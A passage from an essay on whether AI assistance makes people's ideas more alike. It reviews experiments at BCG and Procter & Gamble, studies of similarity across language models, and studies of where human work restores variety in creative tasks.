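The spread is the standard deviation of quality, and m is the expected maximum of n independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For 10 ideas m is 1.54, and for 100 it is 2.51. The correlation is how much ideas succeed or fail together. For example, ten shoe ideas for nurses will all fail if nurses are happy with the shoes they have. Picking the best of the ten takes advantage only of the part of quality that differs from idea to idea, which has a standard deviation of spread × √(1 − correlation), so the shared risk remains.

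A second illustration takes its averages from the design students' creativity ratings, which were 4.04 for ideas from people without AI and about 4.56 for ideas from people with it. The other inputs are assumptions: a spread of 1 in both groups, and no correlation among the ideas of people without AI.

| | Expected best of 10 | Expected best of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 5.58 | 6.55 |
| With AI, correlation 0 | 6.10 | 7.07 |
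| With AI, correlation 0.37 | 5.78 | 6.55 |
| With AI, correlation 0.56 | 5.58 | 6.22 |

AI's advantage disappears when the correlation among AI-assisted ideas reaches about 0.56 if the firm picks from 10 ideas, or about 0.37 if it picks from 100. Similarity does more harm in a bigger search because a firm collects many ideas in the hope of finding an outlier, and near-copies rarely include one. These break-even points are higher if people's ideas are also somewhat correlated without AI, as they probably are.

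Ideas can be semantically similar without being correlated in quality, and the reverse is also true. Two running shoes can have almost the same description and sell very differently, while a hiking boot and a dance shoe can both fail because the company has no shops. Nobody has estimated the correlation in quality for BCG's shoe ideas, so we can't use the formula to tell whether the firm's best idea would get better or worse. In the study of college products by Terwiesch and colleagues, GPT-4's ideas were less varied than the students' but took 35 of the top 40 places. The higher average quality of GPT-4's ideas more than made up for their similarity in that study.

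### Specialists at Procter & Gamble

In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, several of the same researchers tested AI in product development at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble in 2024. The 791 participating employees spent a day on problems facing their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool that ran on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from a commercial role. Expert evaluators scored the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

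Among employees who worked alone without AI, technical staff proposed more technical solutions and commercial staff proposed more market-oriented ones. With AI, this difference disappeared. The company lost one source of variety, but the individual proposals may have improved as a result, since a company has to be able to both make and sell a new product. Quality scores did not depend significantly on how technical a proposal was, so there is no sign that the blending did harm.

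AI also seems to have replaced much of what a colleague from the other field would have contributed. Compared with one person without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37, and pairs with AI 0.39. Adding a second person raised scores by 0.24 without AI but only about 0.02 with it. However, AI users' proposals were more than twice as long, which may have helped their scores.

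A second person may still matter for exceptional proposals. Among people who worked alone without AI, 5.8 percent produced a proposal in the top tenth of all submissions. The share was 9.2 percentage points higher for pairs with AI. It was only 1.9 points higher for individuals with AI, an increase that could easily be chance. The evidence is thin, because the difference between pairs and individuals with AI just misses the usual significance threshold (p = 0.06), and pairs with AI did not clearly beat pairs without it (p = 0.19). Still, a company that wants outstanding ideas shouldn't conclude from the averages that one employee with a chatbot can replace a mixed pair.

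Before developing a proposal, each person or pair wrote five ideas and chose one. With AI, the mean quality of the ideas rose, while the gap between the best and worst of the five stayed about the same. This is good evidence that AI does not have to ruin a search for one winning idea, but it compares only ideas from the same person or pair. Hundreds of employees using AI might still submit much the same five ideas, which is the kind of similarity the BCG experiment found.

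AI users were worse at picking their best idea. They picked it roughly 37 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for pairs without AI and 20 percent for a random pick. The ideas AI users chose were still better than those chosen by pairs without AI, because they came from a better set. A firm might do even better by generating ideas with AI and having a team choose among them without it, but the researchers did not test that combination.

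### Using several models

Dell'Acqua and colleagues propose that a firm could restore variety by using several AI models or by having people do more of the work without AI. Using several models helps only if they produce different ideas.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to each of 25 leading models, repeating each request 50 times. They measured similarity with vectors, as in the BCG study, but used a different encoder. For the same request, the similarity between different models' answers averaged 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Answers from a single model usually averaged above 0.8, so mixing models seems to add a little variety. The researchers warn that it may not add much, because the models' training overlaps.

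These numbers make the models look more alike than they are, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format, as Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. When they compared answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72. The original study's answers still showed some convergence, since pairs of them exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

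Neither study has a human comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that most of them came from language models. The BCG experiment is stronger here because its control group answered the same shoe question without AI.

Counting ideas is clearer than measuring similarity. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from three companies for a metaphor about time, 80.5 percent of the answers compared it to a river. People might do the same, since this is one of the oldest metaphors for time. But a company that consulted all 15 models to find a less obvious metaphor would still mostly get the river.

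Better prompts help somewhat. In the same study, the most effective rewordings cut the most common idea's share from 48 to about 35 percent of the answers that fit a clear category, but they did not significantly increase the number of distinct ideas. In *IDEAFix*, Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tried 25 prompts, many using established creativity methods such as brainstorming, on five models with 81 design briefs. Simple prompting strategies made the ideas more original, but the different models' ideas remained similar.

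*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test of several models with human users. Its 247 participants wrote two short essays with no AI, with one assistant, or with two assistants that came from different companies and had different roles. For a persuasive essay, for instance, one assistant raised counterarguments and the other checked logic and evidence. The average similarity of the writers' main points was 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two.

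Two assistants appear to have prevented the loss of variety without lowering the essays' quality. But the difference between one and two assistants could be due to chance (p = 0.065), and the design can't separate the effect of a second model from the effect of different roles. The assistants also gave only short feedback, so writers could not copy whole answers as the BCG consultants did. More writers felt overwhelmed or confused with two assistants than with one.

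### Leaving the first idea to people

Human work seems to be a more dependable source of variety, but its effect depends on when it comes in the process. The experiment in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* passed stories through a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. In some chains, a different person did each step. In others, GPT-4 Turbo filled every role or all but one. The 333 participants and the model produced 427 drafts and revisions.

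The researchers measured diversity as 1 minus the average similarity between stories that answered the same prompt. Diversity averaged 0.53 in the all-human chains and 0.19 in the all-AI chains, though raters judged the AI stories more creative (5.10 against 4.35 on a seven-point scale). Adding people in one role recovered part of the lost diversity. The diversity of the final stories was 0.40 when people did the revising, 0.36 when a person wrote the plan, 0.28 when a person wrote the draft, and 0.21 when people only reviewed.

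Human planning seems to be the most efficient option, because a plan could be as short as 60 words and most of the variety remained after the AI's later work. Human revision yielded slightly more variety but the lowest average creativity, 4.54. However, each arrangement had only about 24 chains, and none of the four differed significantly from the all-AI chains in creativity. The many BCG consultants who barely changed GPT-4's text probably resembled the reviewers, who added little variety.

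*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) found a similar pattern with metaphors. Native and non-native English speakers wrote without AI, with metaphors that AI suggested, or with their own metaphors and AI help only in explaining them. The researchers measured how close each metaphor was to the average of the others, so lower numbers mean more variety.

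| | Without AI | AI suggests the metaphor | AI helps with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

AI suggestions made the metaphors more alike in both groups, but AI help with explanations left the metaphors about as varied as before. That help did make the explanations more alike, so a firm that uses AI to polish writing can expect more uniform wording even if the ideas stay different.

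Without AI, non-native speakers produced more varied metaphors than native speakers, but this advantage was no longer detectable when AI supplied the ideas. The change was not statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence that international firms could lose some of the benefit of employing people with different backgrounds.

Asking AI to imitate a varied workforce was not a good substitute for a real one. Dong and Yakura gave three models the backgrounds of their participants, and the best of the three reached only about 75 percent of the diversity that people achieved without AI. Having the models write in the participants' native languages helped but did not close the gap.

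### Why people take AI's ideas anyway

A separate panel of 351 people rated the metaphors. Writers who received AI's ideas earned higher creativity ratings, and the gains depended on AI supplying the idea. According to Dong and Yakura, this sets private incentives against the collective good, because a writer who accepts a suggestion gets all the benefit of a better rating while everyone who uses the pool shares the loss of variety. The exception was non-native speakers who worked with AI in their own language, which helped both their ratings and the pool's variety.

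BCG's consultants were in much the same position, because extra recognition depended on how good their own answers were. A firm that asks people to write down their ideas before opening a chat tool asks them to give up some personal advantage. It may need to enforce the rule, or reward ideas that are missing from colleagues' lists.

People may also not realize how common their ideas are. Khan and Wester (2026), in *Seeing the Hivemind*, built a tool that generates 12 answers to a user's request and maps where they cluster. A slider lets the user steer new answers away from the cluster. In automated tests, this increased semantic diversity by 85 to 167 percent. In a study with 16 people, 11 were willing to use the strongest setting for several tasks, compared with 3 for ordinary AI output.

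The map covers one model's usual answers but leaves out the ideas colleagues have already submitted. If graders prefer the usual answer, a consultant who wants a high grade still has a good reason to submit it.
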